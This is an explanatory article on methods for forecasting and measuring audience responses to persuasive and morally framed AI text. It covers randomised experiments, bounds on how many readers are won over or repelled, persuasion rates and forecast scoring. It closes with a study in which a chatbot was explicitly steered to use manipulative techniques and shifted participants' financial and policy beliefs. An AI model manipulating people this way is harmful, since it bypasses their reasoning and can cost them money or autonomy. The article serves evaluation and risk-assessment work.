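# Forecasting how audiences respond to persuasive and morally framed AI-generated content

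## What is being forecast, and why it is difficult

A language model's answer can change what readers believe, what they judge to be right, and sometimes what they do. Forecasting audience response means trying to predict how large these changes will be and how much they will vary between readers. The techniques come mostly from experimental psychology and survey research. The problem is as old as the study of rhetoric, but it has become more pressing because AI companies now test how persuasive their models are, and the European Union has begun to ask them to.

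In a hypothetical case, a chatbot writes a 200-word argument for presumed consent to organ donation, the policy under which doctors may use a dead person's organs unless that person opted out while alive. A thousand people read it and then say whether they support the policy. The argument persuades 120 who would otherwise have said no. Another 60 would have said yes, but they find the argument presumptuous and say no. The other 820 answer as they would have without it. Any forecaster has to reckon with this pattern, in which some readers are persuaded, most are unmoved and some are repelled. She might try to predict whether support will rise, by how much, or how many people the argument will put off. It is much harder to predict whether one particular reader will be among the 60.

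### Persuasion, moral framing and moral influence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) adopts a broad definition of persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion is open about its aim, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the other person free to consider them. Manipulation bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Coercion, which takes options away, is distinct from both.

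Other writers distinguish manipulation from persuasion slightly differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation by the target's lack of full awareness or understanding, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats manipulation and persuasion as overlapping, whereas Akbulut and colleagues treat one as part of the other. The distinction matters less for forecasting than it might seem, because the figure of 120 is the same whether the chatbot persuaded those readers with accurate transplant statistics or an invented story about a dying child. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it records that people changed, regardless of the cause. Determining whether the influence was legitimate requires examining the text.

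A frame is the organising idea or story line that gives an issue its meaning. In *Moral reframing*, a review of research on moral argument in politics, Feinberg and Willer (2019) call framing moral when the story line rests on moral concerns. The chatbot could write that presumed consent saves people who are dying on waiting lists, that fellow citizens owe it to one another, or that it is cheap to administer. The first two frames are moral and the third is not. Feinberg and Willer sort moral concerns using moral foundations theory, which has five categories: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Because people weigh these concerns differently, a writer can use moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of a value the reader already holds, even if the position's usual supporters would not put it that way. Their example is an appeal to conservatives that supports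 same-sex marriage by citing gay Americans' patriotism rather than equal rights.

The same mechanism can also repel people. A reader who believes dead bodies are sacred may see an argument about the public's need for organs as a kind of desecration and end up more opposed than she was before reading it.

Moral framing is a feature of the text, while moral influence is any change the text makes to how a reader judges, reasons about or acts on questions of right and wrong. Either can occur without the other. A sermon may have no effect on its listeners, while a practical answer without moral language may lead readers to overlook a family's wishes by treating them as an administrative detail.

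Moral influence can affect at least four things, and a forecast for one does not apply to the others. The easiest to measure is a person's judgment about a specific case, such as whether it is right to take a man's kidneys when he neither agreed nor refused.

A person relies on a moral principle to reach a verdict. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, distinguish two such principles: deontology, which holds that morality means following certain rules, and utilitarianism, which holds that it means producing the greatest overall well-being. Verdicts alone do not show which principle a person is relying on. Someone who refuses to sacrifice one person for five may be following a rule, or may just not care much about the five. Lyu and colleagues therefore give each participant 20 dilemmas and use a statistical method called process dissociation to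 estimate the strength of each inclination separately. They also ask about public policies, because a real change of principle should carry over to topics the conversation did not cover.

A forecast can also concern what a person notices as morally relevant, which psychologists call moral sensitivity. After reading the argument, someone may see for the first time that the family's grief matters, and still give the same survey answer. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) measures something close to this. Participants rate their support for a technology from 1 to 7, then separately rate how far that position is connected to their core moral beliefs. A person can stay at 5 on the first question and come to treat the matter as one of right and wrong.

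The last thing to forecast is behavior, which may not match people's attitudes. Many people approve of organ donation, for example, but never register as donors. Akbulut and colleagues follow their belief questions with tasks that have real stakes, including one that asks participants to commit money.

### How researchers measure an effect

Asking people the same question before and after they read something can't show on its own that the text changed their answers. They may have changed their minds for some other reason, or answered differently because they had seen the question before. A randomised experiment addresses this by using chance to decide who reads what. For example, a coin toss might assign 1,000 people to read the chatbot's argument and another 1,000 to read a neutral description of the policy. Groups this large will be much alike in age, politics and temperament, so if their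 answers differ by more than chance would explain, the argument caused the difference.

The second thousand are the control group, and what they read determines what the experiment measures. In the experiments of Kodapanakkal and colleagues, the control participants read a neutral description of a technology, and everyone else read the same description with either moral arguments or arguments about cost and efficiency added, so the comparison isolated the effect of the arguments. Akbulut and colleagues compared people who talked to a model with control participants who read information cards favouring one side. Their comparison measured what the conversation added to one-sided reading, which is a different and probably smaller effect.

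A message's treatment effect is the difference it makes, which such a comparison estimates. The average effect is that difference averaged over everyone in the audience. If 46% of those who read the chatbot's argument support presumed consent, against 40% of the control group, the average effect is 6 percentage points. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 40% to 46% is 6 points, though it is also a 15% increase. The experiment cannot show that the argument won over 120 people and lost 60, because nobody both reads the argument and goes without it, and an argument that won over 60 people and lost none would give the same result.

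Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into a standardised effect size. The most common is Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If readers average 55 on a support scale from 0 to 100 and the control group averages 50, with a standard deviation of 25, then d is 0.2. With a standard deviation of 10, the same difference gives a d of 0.5. A large d can therefore come from a strong message or from an audience whose members give similar answers.

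Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together. If a forecaster predicts that three arguments will move support by 2, 4 and 6 points, and experiments find 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1 even though every forecast was double the measured effect.

### The language model as author and as forecaster

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in an enormous amount of text. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It is well known that chatbots can write persuasive messages. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of marketing professionals who use language models to write product descriptions and targeted advertisements.

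The same program can also forecast how readers will respond. A researcher describes a reader to it, perhaps a retired nurse from Ohio who goes to church, and asks how she would answer after reading the argument for presumed consent. Doing this with a thousand different descriptions produces a simulated audience. The researcher can also ask directly what share of readers would be persuaded. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) describes a growing line of work in which researchers give models demographic backstories and try to reproduce survey results or replay classic experiments. In *Measuring the Effect of Influential Messages on Varying Personas*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) asked models to predict how a given person or group would respond to a news headline, including whether the response would be favourable and how strong it would be.

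Language models might be able to predict how audiences will respond, since the text they learn from includes many people agreeing, objecting and taking offence. But those people chose to write something down, and most readers of most arguments write nothing, so the text may not represent them. If a model writes a fluent answer in the voice of a retired nurse, that isn't evidence that retired nurses would respond that way.

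Forecasts have to be checked against data from people. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* scores models against randomised experiments run by Upworthy, a website that tested competing headlines on its visitors. These data are valuable because they record real behaviour, but they show only how many times each headline appeared and how many clicks it drew. Because they include no information about the readers, they can test a forecast about the whole audience but not one about a particular reader, such as the nurse.

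### Two opposed starting thoughts

People may vary too much for such forecasts to succeed. Aristotle wrote in *Rhetoric* that individual cases are "so infinitely various that no systematic knowledge of them is possible". Feinberg and Willer suggest that a reframed message's success may depend on how firmly the text ties the policy to the reader's value, which aspect of that value it emphasizes, who delivers it, and in what country. When the author is an AI, even the direction of the effect is disputed. Lyu and colleagues explain that readers might lower their guard because a machine seems to have no agenda, or might dismiss it on moral questions because it feels nothing. A chatbot can also say something different to each reader.

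The opposing view is that authors, advertisers and critics have always anticipated a range of reactions without foreseeing each one. A comic playwright can write a joke without knowing which audience members will laugh. Aristotle took a similar view, observing that medicine asks what will cure a class of patients, not Socrates in particular, and that rhetoric should likewise study what seems probable to people of a given type. He sorted these types by age and fortune. He described elderly men as cynical, distrustful and guided more by what is useful than by what is noble, and he held that people in general think well of speeches that reflect their own character. Critics of film and television rely on similar generalizations. Plantinga (2018) argues in *Screen Stories* that such stories affect viewers' welfare and are therefore open to praise or condemnation, which requires some idea of how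 audiences respond, though not of how each viewer will.

Predicting how a named person will respond is much harder than predicting what proportion of an audience will respond that way, and much of the disagreement about forecasting goes away once it is clear which is meant. An insurer can price fire insurance without knowing which houses will burn down, but it has decades of records on similar houses. There may be no such records for a new argument about a new policy.

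The second thought also has a weakness, because authors and critics rarely put their expectations into figures and check them. "Some will agree, most will shrug and a few will be annoyed" is true of nearly any argument about a contested policy, whereas a forecast of 120 and 60 could turn out wrong. Aristotle's portrait of old men may be shrewd or prejudiced, and we can't tell which from the portrait alone. The two sides still differ on two empirical questions: how much of the variation among people is associated with things a forecaster can know beforehand, and whether a pattern that holds for one message holds for the next.

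### Who needs the forecast, and for what

When developers decide whether to release a model and with what restraints, they can observe the model's own behaviour more reliably than anything else, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. Counting how often the model uses manipulative techniques (its propensity) is fairly easy, but measuring how much it changes people (its efficacy) requires human participants. If propensity predicted efficacy, developers could forecast influence from transcripts alone.

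In the European Union, forecasting audience response is becoming part of how AI providers document risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that accompanies the EU's AI Act, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that providers must always assess. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk, decide whether it is acceptable, and keep mitigating it until it is. The European Commission's taskforce on the Code has also discussed forecasting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. That discussion concerned when AI systems will reach capabilities that could pose systemic risks, not how audiences will react to AI-generated content.

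Evaluators need to forecast the size of an effect before they recruit anyone, because the forecast determines how many participants they must pay. For one of their experiments, Kodapanakkal and colleagues calculated that 950 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.20. If they had expected an effect half as large, they would have needed about four times as many participants.

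Regulators must decide what to prohibit. Akbulut and colleagues quote Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities where these "cause or are likely to cause" significant harm. Judging what is likely requires a forecast, and forecasting the average effect may be the wrong approach, since a model could have no effect on nearly everyone and seriously harm a few people. Akbulut and colleagues also raise the opposite concern, that harms too small to matter to any one person may add up to a large harm to society.

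Public-health communicators must decide which poster to print and whether one version will work for everyone. *PHORECAST* (Qadri, Nhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for training models to help with this decision. More than a thousand people in the United States each reacted to five health campaigns, rating their motivation to change and eight emotions, including shame, anger and hope. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) uses models that stand in for particular people to predict how effective each person would find a message. People may find a message effective without acting on it. A campaign manager choosing between two anti-smoking posters with the same average effect would also want to know whether one of them makes sixty in every thousand smokers angry enough to stop listening.

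## What a range of audience responses can mean

Suppose a forecaster tells that campaign manager that an anti-smoking poster will move smokers "between 2 and 10 points". She could mean that she is unsure of the average effect, which she thinks lies in that range. She could mean that the poster will move some smokers by 2 points and others by 10. Or she could be talking about posters in general, some of which have an average effect of 2 points and others 10. People also confuse these ranges with the spread of responses, which is how widely smokers' answers differ after they see the poster. That spread is usually much wider, and most of it existed before the poster went up.

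Uncertainty about an average effect comes from testing a limited number of people. The presumed-consent experiment estimated an average effect of 6 points, with 1,000 people in each group. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the average effects that are plausible given the data, runs from 1.7 to 10.3 points. With 100,000 people in each group, it would run from 5.6 to 6.4.

Experiments often leave this range wide. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, sent weekly messages about electricity and hot water use to 233 students in Beijing dormitories. Compared with plain text feedback, personalised suggestions from a language model raised the saving rate by 18.3 percentage points for electricity and 9.8 for hot water. Working back from the published p-values gives 95% intervals of very roughly 4 to 33 points for electricity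 and −1 to 21 points for hot water. Neither interval shows whether some students reacted to the advice by using more electricity or hot water.

The spread of responses does not shrink when researchers recruit more people. In Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts*, 727 Americans rated the morality of short scenarios from −4 to 4. Ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 1.3 or 1.4. When the researchers randomly split the ratings into two halves, the averages of the halves differed by 0.23 points. A larger sample would bring that difference closer to zero but leave the standard deviation about the same. Nobody had tried to persuade the participants, so none of the spread was an effect of a message.

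Average effects also vary from one message to another. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared several get-out-the-vote experiments by the share of non-voters each contact method brought to the polls. Phone calls brought in about 20% in one experiment and under 5% in another, and door-to-door canvassing brought in 26% in one place and 12% in others. Some of that variation is sampling error, and the elections differed too, so the effects of the calls themselves probably varied less than these figures. But a forecast for a new message has to allow for whatever variation is real. If arguments on some topic have average effects centred on 4 points with a standard deviation of 3, the 95% range for a new argument's average effect is about −2 to 10 points, and even testing one earlier argument on a million people would not narrow that range.

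That leaves the spread of effects, which is the hardest of these to learn about.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define an individual effect by imagining two answers for every reader. Y(1) is the answer she would give after reading the argument, and Y(0) is the answer she would give at the same moment if she had not read it. Each answer is scored 1 if it supports presumed consent and 0 otherwise. Her individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0), which is 1 if the argument causes her to support presumed consent, −1 if it causes her not to, and 0 if her score is the same either way.

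An experimenter can observe a reader's opinion after she reads an argument or her opinion at that same time if she hasn't read it, but not both. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Asking for her opinion beforehand does not solve it, because her earlier answer may differ from the one she would have given later without reading the argument. Medical researchers can sometimes run a crossover study, in which the same patient takes a drug one month and goes without it the next, but a reader cannot go back to not having read an argument.

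An experiment does show how Y(0) and Y(1) are each distributed, because the control group is a fair sample of everyone's Y(0) and the readers are a fair sample of everyone's Y(1). These two distributions give the totals in the table below. *Individual Treatment Effect* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025) uses the same layout for patients whom a treatment helps or hurts. In the table, t is the share of people who would support the policy either way.

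| | Would not support it without the argument (60%) | Would support it without the argument (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Would not support it after reading (54%) | Opposed either way: 14% + t | Repelled: 40% − t |
| Would support it after reading (46%) | Won over: 46% − t | In favour either way: t |

Every row and column adds up whatever t is, so we cannot work out t from the totals. It can be anything from 0% to 40%, because no cell can be negative. If t is 40%, the argument won over 6% of the audience and repelled nobody. If t is 0%, it won over 46% and repelled 40%. The net gain is 6 points in both cases. The audience described earlier, with 120 people in a thousand won over and 60 repelled, has a t of 34%.

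These limits are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. They are sharp, meaning that every value between them fits the data. The far end is hard to believe here, since it requires everyone who would have supported presumed consent to turn against it after reading 200 words. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) similarly notes that the bounds are reached only in extreme cases, and that randomisation cannot tighten them. We may well be right to dismiss the far end, but we would be relying on our beliefs about people rather than on evidence from the experiment.

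Information about the readers can tighten the bounds, as Kallus (2022) shows in *What's the Harm?*. Suppose the researchers ask everyone beforehand whether they trust doctors, and half do. Among those who trust doctors, support is 70% without the argument and 86% with it. Among the rest, it is 10% without and 6% with. The overall figures are still 40% and 46%, but the bounds can now be calculated within each half. In the trusting half, the argument repelled at most 14%, because only 14% withhold support when shown it. In the distrustful half, it repelled at least 4%, since support fell by that much, and at most 10%, since only 10% would have supported the policy without it. Averaging the halves puts the share repelled between 2% and 12%, compared with 0% to 40% before. The share won over is always 6 points higher, so it lies between 8% and 18%.

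This is a big improvement, and it proves that the argument put some people off, which the overall figures could not do. I chose convenient numbers, though. A question that barely predicts people's answers would leave the bounds almost unchanged.

We still cannot say much about any one reader. Zhang and Richardson ask what prediction interval for an individual effect would be right at least 95% of the time, whatever the hidden value of t. When support in both groups lies between 5% and 95%, the only such interval runs from −1 to 1, so the reader may be won over, repelled or unmoved. The interval has to include −1 because up to 40% of people might have been repelled, and 1 because up to 46% might have been won over. Splitting the audience by trust in doctors does not help, since both halves still meet the condition on support.

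The prediction becomes very precise when the behaviour is rare. If an argument raises the share of people who register as donors from 1% to 2%, it can have affected at most 3% of people, counting both directions. "No effect" is therefore a valid 95% prediction for any given reader, even though the argument doubled registrations.

### The persuasion rate

Six points is a modest gain if 60% of the audience was there to be convinced, and a large one if only 10% was. DellaVigna and Kaplan's persuasion rate takes account of this by dividing the average effect by the share of people not already convinced. It also corrects for people who never received the message:

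persuasion rate = (support in treated group − support in control group) ÷ (difference in exposure × share not already convinced)

If everyone in the treated group reads the argument and nobody in the control group does, the difference in exposure is 1 and the rate is 6 ÷ 60, or 10%. If only half the treated group reads it, the same 6 points imply a rate of 20%.

A persuasion rate can depend heavily on how exposure is measured. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared American towns whose cable companies carried Fox News by 2000 with towns whose companies did not, and found that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Using the same voting data, they estimated a persuasion rate of 3% to 8% when they counted as viewers everyone who recalled watching in the past week, and 11% to 28% when they counted only people whose viewing diaries showed at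 least one full half-hour.

The 10% figure for presumed consent also assumes that the argument repels nobody. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the probability that a person would act after the message, given that she would not have acted without it. In the table above, that is the share won over divided by 60%. The net gain equals the share won over only if the share repelled is zero. Jun and Lee also object to DellaVigna and Kaplan's formula when exposure is partial. Its numerator then reflects people who watched because their cable company carried the channel, while its denominator counts the unconvinced in the whole town. They conclude that the result is not, in general, the persuasion rate of any actual population.

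Without the assumption, the rate can only be bounded, as with the shares. For presumed consent, the formula in Jun and Lee (2025), *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, gives a range of 10% to 77%. In the audience where 120 people in a thousand were won over, the rate is 120 ÷ 600, or 20%, twice what the simple formula gives.

It is fairly reasonable to assume that a reminder to vote repels nobody, but much less reasonable to assume this of a moral argument about what doctors may do with the dead. The 2025 paper gives distrust, annoyance and perceived coercion as reasons a message might backfire. DellaVigna and Kaplan also describe an experiment by Gerber, Karlan and Bergan in which people given a free subscription to a right-wing newspaper became slightly more likely to vote Democratic, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

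*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) distinguishes the forward persuasion rate, used above, from a backward rate, which is the share of observed actions attributable to the message. If the argument repelled nobody, the backward rate is 6 ÷ 46, so about 13% of the readers who support presumed consent do so because of the argument. A regulator could use this figure to see how much of the support for a policy came from a chatbot.

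### Estimating the spread of effects on a scale

Suppose that people rate their support from 0 to 100 before and after the experiment. In the control group the average change is 0, but individual changes have a standard deviation of 12, because the same person may say 60 on Monday and 70 on Tuesday. Among readers of the argument, the average change is 3 points and the standard deviation is 13.

The extra variation among readers may show how much the argument's effect differs from reader to reader. A reader's change is the change she would have made anyway plus the effect of the argument. If the two are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. The variance is 144 in the control group and 169 among readers, which leaves 25 for the effects, or a standard deviation of 5.

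If the effects also follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the argument lowered support among about 27% of its readers, even though it raised average support. An effect of zero is 3 points, or 0.6 standard deviations, below the average effect, and about 27% of a normal distribution lies below that point.

Counting the readers whose rating fell is the wrong way to get this figure. If the changes are bell-shaped, about 41% of people who read the argument gave a lower rating the second time, but so did half the control group, who had read no argument.

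The example also shows how much the ranges can differ in width. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% interval for the average effect is about 1.9 to 4.1 points. The middle 95% of individual effects runs from about −7 to 13. The ratings might have a standard deviation of 25 and cover most of the scale.

Even when both assumptions hold, the comparison needs a lot of data because it depends on the small difference between 12 and 13. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard deviation of the effects could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 7. With 100 in each, the researchers could not rule out that the argument moved everyone by the same amount.

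The independence assumption can fail in ordinary ways. If a person's rating was already going to drift up to 95, the argument can add only 5 points, whereas a person drifting down has plenty of room to rise. Upward drift then goes with smaller effects, which partly hides the spread of effects in the readers' total. With a correlation of −0.3 between drift and effect, the same 12 and 13 imply that effects have a standard deviation of almost 10 and that the argument moved about 38% of people the wrong way.

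When researchers know nothing about how the two potential outcomes depend on each other, the possible extremes are perfect positive and perfect negative dependence. *Partial Identification of Distributional Parameters in Triangular Systems* (2014) uses these two cases to explain the classical bounds. Under perfect positive dependence, the people who would have risen most without the argument also rise most with it, and the effects have a standard deviation of 1. Under perfect negative dependence, the order is reversed and the standard deviation is 25.

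The bell curve matters just as much. Suppose the argument raises support by about 11 points among 26% of readers and does nothing to the others. The average effect is still 3 and the standard deviation is still 5, but nobody moved the wrong way. If those others each lost a tiny fraction of a point instead, the average and standard deviation would hardly change, and about 74% of readers would have moved the wrong way. (Whether we should care about a loss that small is another matter.)

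Dropping both assumptions gives a range instead of a single estimate. *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2023) derives bounds on the shares of winners and losers using only the distribution of outcomes in each group, and Kallus gives a general formula for outcomes on a scale. If the changes in each group are bell-shaped with the figures above, Kallus's formula puts the share who moved the wrong way between practically 0% and about 90%. The 27% is a reasonable guess for someone who accepts both assumptions, but it depends mostly on them.

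### Scoring a forecast range

The usual test of prediction intervals is their coverage, the share that contain the actual result. This takes many forecasts, because a single miss proves little. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% intervals for the average effects of 20 arguments. If she has judged her uncertainty correctly, about 18 should contain the result. Getting 17 could easily be bad luck, but if only 14 do, her intervals are almost certainly too narrow, since a forecaster with true 90% coverage would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

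A forecaster can get good coverage without knowing anything. The forecast "Support will change by somewhere between −100 and 100 percentage points" is always right, but it doesn't help a manager choose between two posters, because it applies equally to both. Zhang and Richardson's interval from −1 to 1 has the same defect, though in that case the data do not justify anything narrower. A forecaster could even achieve exactly 95% coverage by giving the whole scale 19 times out of 20 and a range that is certain to be wrong the other time.

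A forecast range has to be judged by its width as well as by whether it contains the result. One common rule, the interval score, adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside. Suppose the average effect turns out to be 6 points. A forecast of 2 to 8 contains the result and scores 6. A forecast of 7 to 9 misses by 1, so it scores 2 + 20 = 22. A forecast of −20 to 30 contains the result but scores 50, which is worse than the narrow forecast that missed.

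When the forecast is a distribution of answers, researchers measure how far it is from the observed distribution. Dillion and colleagues use several measures, including total variation distance and earth mover's distance. Total variation distance is the share of people who would have to switch answers for the forecast to match the result. Earth mover's distance also counts how many steps along the scale they would have to move. The following example uses a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support.

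| | Strongly oppose | Oppose | Neutral | Support | Strongly support | Total variation | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Forecast A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Forecast B | 0% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Forecast C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0.8 |

Forecasts A and B each put 10% of people in the wrong place, so they have the same error under total variation. But A counts some neutral people as mild supporters, while B counts all the strong opponents as strong supporters, so B's error is four times as large under earth mover's distance. Forecast C has the correct average but a completely wrong spread.

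Because these distances compare only responses, a forecaster can easily score well without knowing anything about the message. Someone who had never seen the argument for presumed consent could copy the control group's figures and predict 40% support. Observed support was 46%, so her total variation distance would be only 6%, better than forecast A's, even though she missed the entire effect. A fair test would measure whether a forecast is closer to the readers' answers than the control group's answers are.

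A forecast of the spread of effects can't be tested directly, because nobody has an observed distribution of effects to compare it with. Two forecasters who predict the same net gain in support but disagree about how many people the argument will repel will get the same score. To find out which is right, we would need them to make different predictions about a particular group, such as whether support will fall among people who distrust doctors.

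## How evaluations of persuasive AI are designed

Most evaluations of persuasive AI resemble the presumed-consent experiment, except that people talk with a live chatbot instead of reading a 200-word argument, and they report their opinions before as well as after. The evaluator chooses the topics, the comparison condition and the outcome to measure, and these choices largely determine what the results can be used to forecast.

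### From choosing a topic to debriefing

The evaluator should fix her list of topics before she sees any results and assign them to participants at random. Otherwise she may test the model only on questions where people are easy to persuade. When the test is a chat, she writes only the instruction to the model, which produces thousands of different conversations, so no single lucky phrase can account for the result.

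A shortage of topics is harder to compensate for. Suppose average effects vary between topics with a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the earlier example. An average over two topics will typically differ from the average over all topics by about 2 points, even with a million participants. With ten topics, the difference falls to about 1 point. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) had 19,145 participants but only two issues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used ten issues, and the AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across them.

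The measured effect can also depend on the comparison condition. Suppose 40% of people support presumed consent after reading a neutral text, 44% after reading a one-sided leaflet and 46% after talking to the chatbot. The chatbot's effect is then 6 percentage points against the neutral text and 2 against the leaflet, so a forecaster who confuses the two figures will be wrong by a factor of three. Some evaluators have the control group chat with a model about an unrelated subject, so that any general effect of typing to a chatbot for ten minutes cancels out. None of these controls shows how the chatbot compares with what people would have read or heard in ordinary life, which is the comparison a regulator would most like to have.

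Asking participants for their opinions beforehand makes the estimated effect more precise, even though random assignment already makes the groups comparable. If answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answer removes 64% of the variance in the later one, so the evaluator needs only about a third as many participants for the same precision. She can also see from the earlier answers who started out opposed.

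Asking participants for their views before the conversation hints at what the study is about. A participant who has just rated presumed consent for organ donation, and then meets a chatbot that keeps bringing up transplants, can guess that she is supposed to change her mind, and she may change her answer to comply. Another participant may repeat her earlier answer to look consistent. The control group feels less of this pressure, so randomisation does not remove the error. A cover story can help by hiding the study's purpose. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in their finance experiments that they were trying out a new investment platform.

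Making participants' choices affect their pay also helps, because people are less willing to give up money than to click "agree" just to please a researcher. But evaluators cannot ask people to risk their savings, so the sums are small and these tests are a poor guide to decisions where people have a lot to lose.

Participants mostly come from online panels of paid survey-takers, and evaluators usually require them to stay in the conversation for a while. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges with the model. This requirement discourages people who dislike the argument from leaving early, since their departure would make the model look more persuasive than it is. It also secures more attention than people would reliably give a stranger's chatbot. If a conversation raises petition signatures by 20 percentage points, but only one person in fifty would have it unpaid, the gain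 across everyone approached is 0.4 points.

Evaluators usually take the final measurement within minutes. A later follow-up shows whether the change lasts, and it reduces the politeness problem, since few people will keep up a polite answer for months. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 of them, about seven in ten, replied. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A forecast of persuasion should therefore specify how long after the persuasion attempt it applies, and even then it may not hold for the three in ten who never replied.

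At the end of a study, evaluators tell participants what they did and why, to protect them from going home with false beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues had invented the charities, funds and food supplements in their study, so they showed every participant a video and a written explanation, followed by a compulsory quiz. A quiz can confirm that participants understood the correction, but their opinions may not return to what they were before the study. If the debriefing does work, a later follow-up measures only the effect that remains after it, and so underestimates how long the effect would last in people who aren't debriefed.

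### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. They recruited 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone or make up facts, which the researchers call non-explicit steering. The rest talked to a model that was told to use particular manipulative techniques, which they call explicit steering.

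In the policy experiments, the model argued for or against proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, participants divided a hypothetical sum (£1,000 in the UK) between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works in 20 minutes but leaves some people groggy and a slower one without that side effect.

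Participants rated their position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted a "flip" when someone who started on the opposite side from the model crossed the midpoint. They counted a "strengthened" belief when someone who started neutral or on the model's side moved at least half the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Participants could then act on their view. The percentages below come from the study's published counts, with the three countries combined.

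| | Information cards | Chat, non-explicit steering | Chat, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Gave up part of a bonus as a donation | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Flipped belief | 35% | 62% | 65% |
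| Asked to see a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health** | | | |
| Strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Flipped belief | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked to see a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Gave up part of a bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In public policy, both versions of the chatbot had larger effects than the cards on beliefs and petitions, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In finance, both had larger effects than the cards on beliefs and on investing the bonus, but not on seeing an adviser. In health, the explicitly steered model flipped more people than the cards did, while the other version strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Neither version had a detectable effect on what people did about their health.

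Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 316 people strengthened their belief after talking to the explicitly steered model and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. Among people who read the cards, 99 strengthened their belief and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 4.8, although the share of people who strengthened their belief was about three times as high with the model as with the cards.

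By these ratios the model did best in finance and worst in health. Yet among people who talked to the model after it was explicitly steered, 59% of the health group strengthened their belief, compared with 49% of the finance group. The finance ratio is higher because the finance cards moved only 17% of readers, while the health cards moved 58%. The health cards took the form of customer reviews and the finance cards gave analysts' opinions, and Akbulut and colleagues raise the possibility that people like reviews better. They also found that participants rated the health chatbot as less knowledgeable and more repetitive, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its script. The difference between domains could therefore come from the model, the audience or the cards, and a forecaster needs to know which before applying it to another domain, such as legal advice.

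The study's outcome measures also don't separately count people who moved away from the position the model argued for, one of the groups that matter most for a forecast. Someone who began at 60 and fell to 30 after the model argued for her own side counts as "not strengthened", as does everyone who stayed at 60.

For every outcome, at least two of the three countries differed. India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and US differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often in the policy and health experiments, but were more willing to act. These comparisons pool everyone in a country, including people who read cards and never used the chatbot, so they show only that Indian participants responded differently to the whole exercise, which had its own policies, funds and sums of money in each country. Testing whether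 AI is more or less persuasive in India would require comparing the chatbot with the cards within each country.

### Why counting manipulative techniques does not predict success

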